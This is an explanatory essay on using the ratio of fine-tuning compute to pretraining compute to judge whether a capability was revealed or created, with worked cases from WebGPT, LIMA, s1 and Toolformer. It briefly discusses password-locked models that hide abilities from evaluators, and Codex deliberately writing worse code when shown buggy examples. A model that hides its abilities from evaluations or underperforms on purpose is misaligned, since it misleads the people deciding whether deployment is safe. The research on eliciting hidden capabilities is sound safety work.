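# Fine-tuning compute relative to pretraining compute as a test of whether a capability was revealed or created

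## What the compute ratio is and what it is meant to show

Developers of large language models do most of the training in one long run, called pretraining, and then adjust the model in much shorter runs, called fine-tuning. The compute ratio of a fine-tuning run is the computation it uses divided by the computation used in pretraining. Sometimes a model fails at a task, then succeeds after a fine-tuning run with a compute ratio far below 1%. People often infer from this that the model already had the ability and the run only revealed it, while the rival interpretation is that the run created it.

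WebGPT is a convenient example because its makers published most of the numbers. In 2021 a team at OpenAI connected GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that training adjusts), to a text-only web browser. At each step the model received a written summary of its current situation, which included the question and the text of the current page near the cursor. It had to reply with a command from a short list, such as searching, following a link or quoting a passage. GPT-3 could not do this without further training, because pretraining on natural language does not give a model the format of valid commands (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021, *WebGPT*). The team therefore recorded 6,209 demonstrations of people answering questions with the same browser, and fine-tuned GPT-3 to issue the commands those people had issued.

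After that it could browse. A side experiment on TriviaQA, a set of short trivia questions, gives a fairly clean measure of the benefit. GPT-3 with a tiny extra run on 256 questions answered 58.7% correctly; with the same tiny run and the browsing model's output to draw on, it answered 69.5%. (The better-known result, that judges preferred WebGPT's answers to the human demonstrators' 56% of the time, also needed a separate model to score answers and a choice of the best among 64 attempts.)

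According to the WebGPT paper, GPT-3 could not operate the browser before fine-tuning, but it already had many of the underlying abilities, including reading comprehension and synthesizing an answer, without any training on the task. On that description, the demonstrations taught a command format and revealed the rest. But a demonstration also contains a person's choices about what to search for, when to abandon a page and which passage to trust, and a TriviaQA score does not distinguish the effect of learning those choices from the effect of learning the format.

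### Why it matters which it was

A developer whose model fails a test for a dangerous ability wants to know whether the model lacks the ability or only failed to show it. *Bits That Count*, a study of what models absorb in fine-tuning, points out that these are different hazards, because a model that already has dangerous knowledge may be one prompt away from using it. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025) reports that people have repeatedly drawn unsuspected abilities out of models, sometimes long after release. A developer who misses such an ability will underestimate the model's potential for harm, and *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) warns that this could lead to a catastrophic decision to deploy the model.

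Whether fine-tuning reveals or creates an ability also affects how much the ability costs to obtain. In *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) argue that if an ability is already in the weights, minimal data and compute may be enough to bring it out, so people with few resources can obtain it. If the ability has to be taught, the barrier is higher and easier to predict. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) quote an estimate of about $50 million for the compute that trained GPT-4, and put the cheapest fine-tuning runs below 0.01% of pretraining cost. For a model of that size, 0.01% is $5,000.

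A model's behaviour does not show whether fine-tuning revealed a capability or created it. Donoway and colleagues note that a hidden ability and a missing one can produce identical scores at the start, and that in both cases the scores can rise as fine-tuning data grows. This is why it is appealing to look instead at how much compute the fine-tuning run used.

### Terms

Pretraining is the long first training run, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text or other data. Fine-tuning is any later training that changes the weights, whether the model imitates examples or makes attempts and receives rewards for good ones (reinforcement learning). This definition leaves open whether fine-tuning reveals a capability or creates it. Davidson and colleagues add that fine-tuning often serves "to elicit specific skills", which partly assumes that the model already had those skills.

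"Capability" is harder to define. Greenblatt and colleagues say they know of no rigorous account and offer an informal one. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it exhibits it under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. In their example of translating single French words into English, the prompt may tell the model to imitate a professional translator but may not contain a French–English dictionary. The test gives no clear answer for WebGPT, because a prompt that lists the browser's commands seems to be only an instruction, but one that contains twenty complete browsing sessions may begin to supply the capability.

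A latent capability is an ability that a model's weights already support but that the model does not show under the prompts tried. Eliciting, or revealing, such an ability means bringing it out by prompting, fine-tuning or other means. Teaching, or creating, an ability means adding one that the weights did not support before. Sources differ on abilities that only fine-tuning can bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues' notion of possession excludes them, while *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* treats fine-tuning, like prompting, as a way to bring out latent abilities.

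The compute-ratio argument relies on the wider usage of "latent", which can make it circular. If "latent" means "whatever a fine-tuning run with little compute brings out", then a low ratio proves latency by definition and tests nothing. The inference is informative only if there is some way to establish that the weights supported the ability without looking at how much compute fine-tuning used.

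### How to calculate the ratio

The unit of training compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication. The usual estimate comes from Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. To process one token (a word or a piece of a word), a model with N parameters performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, so 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. This costs about twice as much, because, as *CWM* (2025) explains in a derivation of the same formula, the computer needs gradients with respect to both the weights and the inputs. The total is 6N per token, and for D training tokens

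$$C = 6ND.$$

GPT-3 has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, the training compute reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced the model.

Now take a dense model, meaning one in which every parameter takes part in processing every token, and fine-tune all of it on text that somebody supplies. Both runs push tokens through the same N parameters, and N drops out:

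$$\frac{C_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{C_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{6ND_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{6ND_{\text{pretraining}}} = \frac{D_{\text{fine-tuning}}}{D_{\text{pretraining}}}.$$

The compute ratio is then a token ratio. Authors disagree about whether the parameter count N should include the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors. Kaplan and colleagues leave them out, but the choice doesn't affect the ratio as long as both runs follow the same convention. The ratio also does not measure what the tokens contain, so fifteen million tokens of expert demonstrations have the same compute ratio as fifteen million tokens of gibberish.

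The compute ratio can be higher than the ratio of fine-tuning data to pretraining data. Davidson and colleagues discuss a method that adds a text-retrieval mechanism to a trained model. The mechanism increases the number of weights by up to 10%, and fine-tuning uses 3% as much data as pretraining, so they put the compute ratio at no more than 0.03 × 1.10, or 3.3%. In reinforcement learning, the model also uses compute to generate the text it learns from.

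Passage length also affects the compute ratio. The estimate ignores attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens of a passage to one another, and attention takes more compute per token as passages get longer. *CWM* gives this compute as 6SdL per token, where S is the passage length in tokens, d the width of the model and L the number of layers. Kaplan and colleagues give N ≈ 12Ld² for a standard model, so attention adds a fraction S/(12d) to the 6N. For the GPT-3 family, attention was typically under 10% of the total. But if a model of width 4,096 were pretrained on passages of 4,096 tokens and fine-tuned on passages of 32,768, its compute ratio would be about 1.5 times its token ratio.

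### The ratio for WebGPT

Davidson and colleagues sampled 100 of the browsing demonstrations and found that they averaged 800 tokens each. Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-3 on the demonstrations, making two to five passes depending on the model's size. Fine-tuning therefore processed 10 to 25 million tokens, compared with 300 billion in pretraining, and Davidson and colleagues round the ratio to about 0.01%. The table shows the ratio for each model, calculated with the 6ND estimate.

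| Model | Passes over the demonstrations | Fine-tuning tokens | Fine-tuning FLOP | Pretraining FLOP | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 760M | 2 | 10 million | 4.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.37 × 10²¹ | 0.003% |
| GPT-3 13B | 5 | 25 million | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.31 × 10²² | 0.008% |
| GPT-3 175B | 3 | 15 million | 1.6 × 10¹⁹ | 3.14 × 10²³ | 0.005% |

The 13-billion-parameter model has the highest ratio, although its fine-tuning run used about an eighth as much compute as the largest model's. All three models were pretrained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their ratios differ only because they made different numbers of passes over the fine-tuning data. Training the scoring model behind the 56% result took about 35 million more tokens, again a ratio of about 0.01%.

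The estimate of 800 tokens per demonstration is probably too low. The browser starts the model with a fresh context at every action, so the fine-tuning run has to process a new copy of the question and the page text with each command. If a demonstration held 30 actions with 1,000 tokens of context each (round numbers for illustration; the true averages may differ), the largest model would have processed about 560 million tokens and its ratio would be near 0.2%. That is almost forty times the figure in the table but still well under 1%, which is where Davidson and colleagues place the typical fine-tuning run.

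### Three questions that share one number

Whether a model already had a capability before fine-tuning depends on its original weights, not on the price of compute. The ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute can therefore only be indirect evidence of whether the capability was already there.

Whether someone with a given budget could obtain the ability depends on the absolute cost of fine-tuning, not on its ratio to pretraining compute. For GPT-3, 0.01% of pretraining is about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. For a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, 0.01% is 10²² FLOP, nearly as much as the entire pretraining of the 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3. Fine-tuning also requires data and skill, which FLOP counts don't include. For example, 6,209 browsing demonstrations at around 15 minutes each take about 1,500 hours of human work. For an evaluator who asks only whether an attacker can afford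 the run, it makes little difference whether the run reveals the ability or teaches it.

Regulators may also use the ratio to judge whether a modified model differs enough from the original that whoever modified it should take on duties of their own. European Union guidance uses a third of the original training compute as an indicative threshold. Such a threshold has to be easy to apply, but it need not mark the point between revealing a capability and creating one. A modifier could stay far below it while adding or exposing a dangerous capability.

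Much of the disagreement about the ratio is over what the original weights already contain. Supporters of the superficial alignment hypothesis, which Zhou and colleagues put forward in 2023, hold that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that later training mostly selects a format for using them. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrast between small adaptation data and vast pretraining data as one of the main pieces of evidence for that view. For ordinary fine-tuning on text, that contrast amounts to the compute ratio. Critics of the hypothesis reply that on many tasks performance levels off only after a substantial amount of further training. A more direct objection is that a short run can create an ability if its data are rich enough.

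Other researchers prefer alternatives to the compute ratio. Davidson and colleagues estimate how much more pretraining would have produced the same improvement. Donoway and colleagues want to measure, in bits, how much information a fine-tuning run adds to the weights. Greenblatt and colleagues deliberately hide abilities in models, so they know in advance which abilities are there. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task at a given level of performance. They decline to set a threshold below which the adaptation counts as superficial, because they see no principled way to choose one.

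## The case that a small ratio marks a capability already present

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021), OpenAI's paper on its code-writing model Codex, includes a version of this inference in a definition. Under that definition, given in an appendix, a model is "capable" of a task if people can get it to do the task by prompt engineering, by altering its internals directly, or by "fine-tuning on a much smaller quantity of data than used in pre-training". A model also qualifies if it is capable of another task that requires the first.

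Chen and colleagues needed the definition to distinguish a model that cannot do better from one that could but doesn't. They preceded each test problem with three solved programming problems. Codex wrote worse code when the three solutions contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and adding an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. To call this misalignment, they required that Codex be able both to write the better code and to recognise when the user wants it. The results with correct examples supported the first requirement. For the second, they assumed that someone could easily fine-tune Codex to detect the instruction. They report no such run, so their verdict of misalignment depends partly on an assumption about what a small amount of fine-tuning would achieve.

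The definition gives no figure for "much smaller". It also requires the technique to bring out latent capabilities and not add new ones, so a separate argument is needed to show which of the two a small run did.

### The comparative-cost argument

The best available argument compares the cost of the fine-tuning run, F, with the cost of learning the whole skill from nothing, S.

1. Without relevant pretraining, training a model to the same level of skill would cost at least S.
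2. The fine-tuning run cost F, and F is far less than S.
3. The fine-tuned model has the skill, and only its earlier training and the fine-tuning run shaped its weights.
4. So the earlier training supplied most of what the skill needs.

People reason this way about each other. If a student passes an advanced French exam after one weekend of study, the examiners will conclude that the student already knew a lot of French, because nobody learns that much in a weekend.

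The argument works only if S is the least compute anyone would need to teach the skill from scratch, using the best data available. If S were the compute needed to learn the skill from ordinary web text, a fine-tuning run on expert demonstrations might use far less just because its data were better.

The total compute of pretraining, P, does not appear in the premises. It comes in because hardly anyone knows S, while developers often publish enough to estimate P. The two comparisons are related by

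$$\frac{F}{S} = \frac{F}{P} \times \frac{P}{S}.$$

The ratio of fine-tuning compute to pretraining compute (F/P) is a good substitute for the ratio of fine-tuning compute to the compute needed to learn the skill from scratch (F/S) only when S is not much smaller than P. For the largest WebGPT model, F/P was about 0.005%. If learning to research questions in a browser from scratch would take a tenth of GPT-3's pretraining compute, F is 0.05% of S, and the argument that the capability was already present is strong. If it would take only 0.01%, F is half of S, and fine-tuning could have taught a large part of the skill.

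Broad skills, such as answering questions on any subject, draw on much of what pretraining provides, so S is plausibly a large fraction of P for these skills. For a narrow skill, such as decoding one particular cipher, S could be tiny. P can also grow while S stays the same. If a developer doubled the length of pretraining by adding text unrelated to the skill, the compute ratio of the same fine-tuning run would halve, but the case for a latent capability would be no stronger.

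Repeating the fine-tuning run on a model with random weights is a partial check on premise 2 and takes only another F of compute. If the second model fails to learn the skill, pretraining must have contributed something to the first one's success. The check does not show how much, because S might be twice F or a million times F.

### Two early cases

InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, is one of the older examples. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022) reports that GPT-3's pretraining took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of compute. A petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Supervised fine-tuning of the 175-billion-parameter model to imitate demonstrations took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, or 0.13% of the pretraining compute, and a reinforcement learning run took 60, or 1.6%.

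Ouyang and colleagues report that, with that amount of compute, reinforcement learning from human feedback made the models more helpful to users than a hundredfold increase in size did. They also saw some evidence that the models followed instructions on tasks the trainers had not supervised, including coding tasks and tasks in languages other than English. This second finding supports the latent-capability view more directly than the amount of compute does, because a model that learns to follow instructions mostly in English and then follows them in other languages must have learned those languages elsewhere.

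Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, cut the data much further. They fine-tuned LLaMa, a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta that had only been pretrained, on 1,000 examples of prompts with good responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. Most came from community websites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the team wrote 200 itself. Training ran for 15 passes, but the team picked its final model from between the fifth and tenth, so that model had processed at most 7.5 million tokens in fine-tuning. If LLaMa had been pretrained on only 300 billion tokens, as GPT-3 was, the compute ratio would be at most 0.0025%.

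Human judges compared the result, LIMA, with other models on 300 prompts. They rated its response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Google's Bard's in 58%. They also tended to prefer it to the same LLaMa model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. If fine-tuning were teaching the model how to be helpful, we would expect 52 times as many examples to teach it more, although the two datasets also differed in quality. LIMA's ability to converse is even more striking. It could hold a coherent conversation over several turns even though its 1,000 examples contained no dialogues. Adding 30 dialogues improved its conversation dramatically, but 30 seem too few to have taught a model to converse.

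Zhou and colleagues took these results as strong support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. But their judges rated responses to everyday requests, such as planning a trip or giving parenting advice, where a helpful style matters a lot. The results are weaker evidence about difficult tasks with right and wrong answers.

### Reasoning from 1,000 examples

Supporters now rely more on a mathematics experiment. In late 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and said it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, looked for the simplest way to get similar behaviour. They collected 59,029 questions, mostly in mathematics, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to generate a reasoning trace and an answer for each. They selected 1,000 of these, favouring variety, long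 traces and questions that two Qwen models had failed to solve. They then fine-tuned the larger of those two models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

The 1,000 examples contain 4.7 million tokens, and the team trained on them five times, for a total of 23.5 million tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues say the model was pretrained on "trillions of tokens". Even if that means only two trillion, fine-tuning took about 0.0012% as much compute as pretraining, and at ten trillion it would be about 0.0002%.

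The hardware provides a separate check on the 6ND estimate of 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips, each of which can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision the team used, so the run cannot have exceeded 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The estimate is well below that limit, and even the limit is less than 0.01% of the compute used for pretraining on two trillion tokens.

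The table lists four of these runs, and its last column roughly compares each one with S. A model that answers written questions has to know a language, so S should be at least the compute needed to pretrain a weak language model. The 760-million-parameter version of GPT-3, which took 1.37 × 10²¹ FLOP, can serve as the weak model, although better data and methods would probably reduce the compute needed today.

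| Run | Fine-tuning FLOP | Compute ratio | Fine-tuning compute as a share of GPT-3 760M's pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, supervised | 4.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.13% | 31% |
| InstructGPT, reinforcement learning | 5.2 × 10²¹ | 1.6% | 380% |
| LIMA | up to 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0025% or less | 0.2% |
| s1 | 4.5 × 10¹⁸ | 0.0012% or less | 0.3% |

InstructGPT is a weaker example than its compute ratios suggest, because its reinforcement learning run used almost four times as much compute as pretraining a small language model. LIMA and s1 used only a few thousandths of that pretraining compute, so the argument from comparative compute is much stronger for them.

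The next table shows the s1 run's results. AIME is a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, MATH500 is a set of competition problems of mixed difficulty, and GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 PhD-level science questions. Muennighoff and colleagues apply budget forcing after training. When the model is about to stop reasoning, they block the stop marker and add the word "Wait", which often leads the model to recheck its work.

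| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (before) | 26.7% | 84.0% | 49.0% |
| s1, without budget forcing | 50.0% | 92.6% | 56.6% |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the gain from fine-tuning alone is seven more correct answers, from 8 to 15. Scores on the two larger tests also rose, but by less.

Several details of the experiment fit the idea that the run brought out an existing ability. Training on all 59,029 examples took 394 chip-hours instead of 7 and gave no clear improvement over the selected 1,000. A model acting as grader judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the 1,000 traces correct. The team later replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, and trained again on the same questions. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on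 AIME 2025. In the same comparison, a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 58.3% and 49.6%. The 58.3% figure is uncertain because elsewhere the paper reports 72.6% for DeepSeek's model on AIME 2024. If 58.3% is right, training on 800 times as many examples made hardly any difference.

Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning, so the ability was already present and fine-tuning "just activates it". However, they started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which its developers had already fine-tuned to follow instructions. The experiment can show at most that the ability was in that model, and some of it may have come from the earlier fine-tuning. The ratio also omits the compute that went into the Gemini model.

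### Elicitation as a general account

Nathan Lambert extends the idea to nearly all of post-training. In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, he compares a language model to a Formula 1 car. A team starts the season with a new chassis and engine, then spends the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems, and often gains more speed from that work than from the new chassis. He argues that developers can likewise extract large improvements from a base model that barely changes. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of its pretraining stayed the same.

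Lambert thinks LIMA got the intuition right for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples can change a model's style and raise its scores on chat evaluations, but those gains don't always carry over to harder tasks. He also rejects the word "superficial". When a base model learns through reinforcement learning to write long chains of reasoning and then scores higher on a range of reasoning tests, its behaviour has changed meaningfully, even if the ingredients were latent.

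His main evidence comes from mathematics. Developers once tried to teach models the subject with supervised examples, in one case up to 14.3 million of them, but he says reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems reaches far higher scores. The small number of problems does not establish that the compute was small, because a model in reinforcement learning may write many attempts at each one. Other researchers dispute whether reinforcement learning only brings out what a model could already do.

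Lambert accepts that fine-tuning can teach new skills. But he thinks it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This is a sensible working rule for a developer deciding how to improve a model, since trying to elicit an ability takes few resources, but it doesn't show whether a particular ability was already there.

Yang (2026), who shared first authorship of s1 equally with three others, discusses the same experiment in the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI*. The thesis concludes what s1 only hypothesized, that if 1,000 examples are enough to produce strong reasoning, the ability must already have been latent. On this account, fine-tuning teaches the model to lay out its existing reasoning as an explicit chain of thought rather than teaching it to reason.

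Yang infers that pretraining sets a ceiling on every later method, including reinforcement learning. In the thesis, Yang writes that no amount of post-training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining. That is true by definition, because only an existing capability can be elicited. The substantive claim is that later training can only elicit capabilities, and the evidence from s1 is a single experiment, on one model and mostly in mathematics. Yang also writes that the wrong answers in the training set suggest fine-tuning is about "learning reasoning patterns". If the model learned patterns it did not already have, then fine-tuning did teach it something about how to reason.

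### From "most of it" to "already there"

Even if the argument from relative compute is right that pretraining supplied most of what a skill needs, the model may still have lacked the skill before fine-tuning, because the missing part can be small but essential.

Another chapter of Yang's thesis gives a clear example, an attempt to teach Llama 3 8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, the contents of 265 little-known articles and stories. Further training on the texts themselves, which total 1.3 million tokens, made the model slightly worse at answering questions about them. Yang then had GPT-4 write 455 million tokens of discussion about how the people, places and ideas in each text relate to one another. After two passes over this material, the model answered 56.2% of 4,609 four-option questions correctly without access to the texts, up from 39.5%.

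Excluding some general web text mixed into the training, that run took about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly 3% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3 760M. If Llama 3 8B was pretrained on at least as much text as GPT-3, the compute ratio was 0.3% or less. Every premise of the comparative-cost argument holds here, and so does its conclusion, because pretraining supplied most of what is needed to answer questions about a story, namely English and general knowledge. But pretraining had not supplied the events of these stories, and Yang rightly describes the run as teaching.

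The best reply is that the synthetic text had to state the facts needed to answer the questions, whereas the s1 examples did not have to contain the solutions to the test problems. The team filtered out training questions whose wording overlapped with the tests, and nearly half the worked solutions were wrong. The run can therefore only have supplied something general, such as a habit of working at length and checking the result. The starting model already solved 8 of the 30 AIME problems, which require several steps of reasoning. It was therefore already capable of multi-step reasoning under the second condition in the Codex appendix, which does not refer to compute.

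But a general method can also be a new ability. A child who can multiply and subtract may learn long division in an afternoon. Nearly all the effort went into learning the earlier arithmetic, yet most people would say the child could not do long division before then.

There is evidence that the content of a small training set matters a great deal. When Muennighoff and colleagues chose 1,000 examples for variety alone, the fine-tuned model scored 26.7% on AIME 2024, no better than before fine-tuning. Keeping a set of 1,000 questions fixed but replacing Gemini's reasoning traces with DeepSeek R1's raised the score on AIME 2025 from 26.7% to 50.0% without budget forcing. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024), models fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either grade-school mathematics or multi-step reasoning questions, did far better on that task than a model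 fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples.

A supporter of elicitation can answer that some examples are better than others at bringing out a capability the model already has. That may be true, but it would fit almost any result of this kind, so it needs independent support. Researchers who hide a known ability in a model beforehand can get that support directly. For an ordinary model, they can check whether it ever finds the solutions before fine-tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues came close to doing this when they ran Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct 64 times on each problem and took the most common answer, which still scored below s1. However, a majority vote discards correct answers that appear in only a few of the 64 attempts, even though those would show that the model could already solve the problem.

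## How much training compute a cheap improvement is worth

The compute ratio measures how much compute a fine-tuning run uses relative to pretraining, but not how much the run improves the model. Improvements are hard to compare across tests, because ten extra points in mathematics and ten extra points in trivia are not equal gains. In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues proposed converting improvements into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of an enhancement is the factor by which pretraining compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement without the enhancement. An enhancement can be a fine-tuning run, a tool, a better prompt or a way of choosing among several answers.

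Suppose a fine-tuning run uses 0.1% as much compute as pretraining but improves the model as much as a twentyfold increase in pretraining compute would. This seems to strengthen the argument that fine-tuning with so little compute reveals a capability rather than creating it, so it matters how the twentyfold figure was obtained.

### How to calculate the gain

Davidson and colleagues define the CEG in four steps:

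1. Train a model with compute C and measure its performance, p, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the performance, p\*, of a model trained with the same compute C and given the enhancement.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p\*.
4. Divide C′ by C.

$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

A CEG of 1 means no gain. The formula leaves out the compute used for the enhancement, an omission that hardly matters when that compute is 0.1% of C but does matter when it is 20%.

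The definition assumes that developers train every model compute-optimally, meaning that they choose the combination of model size and amount of training text that performs best for a fixed compute budget. Davidson and colleagues also assume that the extra compute in step 3 goes into additional general pretraining, not into training on text selected for the task.

Step 3 is difficult because few people can afford to train a model twenty times. Davidson and colleagues relied on published results rather than experiments, looking for cases where a smaller model with the enhancement outscored a larger model without it. In such a case, C′ must be greater than the larger model's training compute, so the ratio of the larger model's compute to the smaller's is a lower bound on the CEG. The bounds therefore depend on which models developers had trained. The largest GPT-3 used 26 times as much compute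 as the 6.7-billion-parameter version, and Google's largest PaLM model used about 67 times as much as its smallest, which is why 26 and 67 each appear more than once in the results.

These lower bounds are less cautious than the term suggests, because they come from favourable comparisons. When Davidson and colleagues had figures from several pairs of models on the same benchmark, they normally kept the highest. They also point out that people who introduce a technique may be tempted to report the benchmarks on which it does best.

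Where no suitable pair existed, they sometimes assumed that performance rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. If multiplying compute by k adds d points, an enhancement that adds g points has

$$\text{CEG} = k^{g/d}.$$

They applied this to a grader that picks the best of several solutions to a mathematics problem. Training the grader on human judgements of each reasoning step, rather than only on final answers, raised the success rate by about 8 points. A model with roughly 200 times the pretraining compute scored 20 points higher, so the CEG is 200^(8/20), or about 8. If the 200-fold increase had added only 4 points, the same 8-point improvement would have had a CEG of 200², or 40,000. A large CEG can therefore result from either a large gain from the enhancement or a small gain from extra pretraining.

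### Toolformer, worked through

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, fine-tuned GPT-J, an open model with about six billion parameters, to use a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search engine, a translator and a separate question-answering system. They wanted to avoid large numbers of human demonstrations, so GPT-J produced most of the training data itself. For each tool they wrote a prompt with a few examples of text that had calls to the tool inserted. GPT-J then inserted calls of its own into ordinary web text, and the team ran the calls and filtered them. They kept a call only if

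$$L^- - L^+ \geq \tau,$$

where L⁺ is GPT-J's prediction error on the words that follow when it has the call and its result. L⁻ is the smaller of its errors with no call at all and with a call but no result. The threshold τ was 1.0 for most tools and 0.5 for the calculator and the translator. In other words, a call survived if its result made the rest of the text easier to predict.

Fine-tuning on the surviving examples took up to 2,000 steps, each with 128 sequences of up to 1,024 tokens. With the 6ND estimate, Davidson and colleagues put the compute at

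$$2{,}000 \times 128 \times 1{,}024 \times 6 \times (6 \times 10^9) \approx 10^{19} \text{ FLOP}.$$

GPT-J's pretraining took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP, so the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute is a little over 0.06%, which they round to 0.1%. GPT-3 took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20 times as much as GPT-J. They therefore record a CEG above 20 on any benchmark where Toolformer beats GPT-3.

The table gives some of Schick and colleagues' scores, in per cent. OPT is a 66-billion-parameter model that took about seven times GPT-J's compute.

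| Benchmark | GPT-J | Toolformer, tools off | Toolformer, tools on | OPT | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASDiv (arithmetic word problems) | 7.5 | 14.8 | 40.4 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| T-REx (facts) | 31.9 | 34.9 | 53.5 | 30.1 | 39.8 |
| Dateset (questions about dates) | 3.9 | 5.9 | 27.3 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 43.9 | 46.7 | 48.8 | 45.7 | 65.9 |
| MLQA, Spanish questions | 15.2 | 19.8 | 20.6 | 0.3 | 3.4 |
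| MLQA, German questions | 16.5 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

Most of the improvement in arithmetic comes from the calculator. Without it, the fine-tuned model scores 14.8% on ASDiv, less than a point above GPT-3. But a lead of less than a point and a lead of 26 points give the same lower bound of 20, because the bound depends only on which model scores higher.

One type of date question asks what day of the week it was 30 days ago, which nobody can answer without knowing today's date. More pretraining can't supply that, and both larger models do worse than GPT-J on the date questions. "More than 20" is technically correct here, but there is no sensible C′ for it to bound. Fine-tuning taught Toolformer to consult a calendar, and today's date is still not in its weights.

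On trivia questions, Toolformer does worse than GPT-3 but better than OPT, which implies a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) above 7. This figure is also not very informative, because OPT scored less than two points higher than plain GPT-J despite using seven times as much training compute.

Davidson and colleagues report no significant improvement in translation from Toolformer. The benchmark, MLQA, tests question answering, with a paragraph in English, a question in another language and an answer expected in English. Compared with GPT-J, Toolformer improved in Spanish and Vietnamese, barely changed in Hindi, and got worse in German, Chinese and Arabic. Schick and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to the web text used for fine-tuning, which may have differed from GPT-J's original data. Toolformer still beat GPT-3 in five of the six languages, so applying the lower-bound rule mechanically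 would give a CEG above 20 in those five. But plain GPT-J beat GPT-3 in all six, mostly because GPT-3 often failed to answer in English. Davidson and colleagues were right to ignore the comparison with GPT-3 here, but their other Toolformer bounds also compare models from different developers with different training data, which they list as a weakness of their estimate.

The way the fine-tuning data was made is better evidence of what GPT-J could already do. GPT-J wrote the tool calls in that data after seeing a few examples in a prompt, so it could form a call before any fine-tuning. But it was poor at choosing useful calls. Schick and colleagues processed more than a million documents and got only a few thousand useful calculator calls. A filter selected these by checking each call against the text that came next, which the model cannot see when it answers a question. The fine-tuning data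 therefore combined an ability GPT-J had with information about when to use it, so the capability was partly revealed and partly created. This conclusion does not depend on the 0.06% or the 20.

Under ordinary decoding, Toolformer starts a tool call only when the marker that opens a call is the most likely next token. Under this rule, the fine-tuned model called a tool on only 8.5% of the questions in another benchmark, WebQuestions, and scored 19.3%. Relaxing the rule so that the marker only had to be among the ten most likely tokens raised tool use to 100% of questions and the score to 26.3%. This second improvement involved no training, so the fine-tuned weights must already have supported it.

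### Gains for other enhancements

Davidson and colleagues surveyed more than a dozen enhancements. The table gives their estimates of cost and gain for seven. The last column shows the compute needed to answer a question with the enhancement, as a multiple of the compute needed without it.

| Enhancement | Training cost, as a share of pretraining | CEG | Cost per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompting (solved examples in the prompt) | 0 | about 2 to more than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
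| Chain of thought (prompting for step-by-step reasoning) | 0 | more than 9 on many benchmarks | 10 times |
| WebGPT | about 0.01% | more than 13 | unchanged |
| Verifier (a grader picks the best of 100 solutions) | about 0.05% | more than 26 | 200 times |
| Toolformer | about 0.1% | 1 to more than 20 | unchanged |
| InstructGPT | about 0.31% | none on many benchmarks; more than 3,900 on following instructions | unchanged |
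| Minerva (further training on carefully cleaned technical text) | about 10% | about 5 to more than 67 | unchanged |

These are historical figures. They describe models from the early 2020s, and several of them don't survive a closer look.

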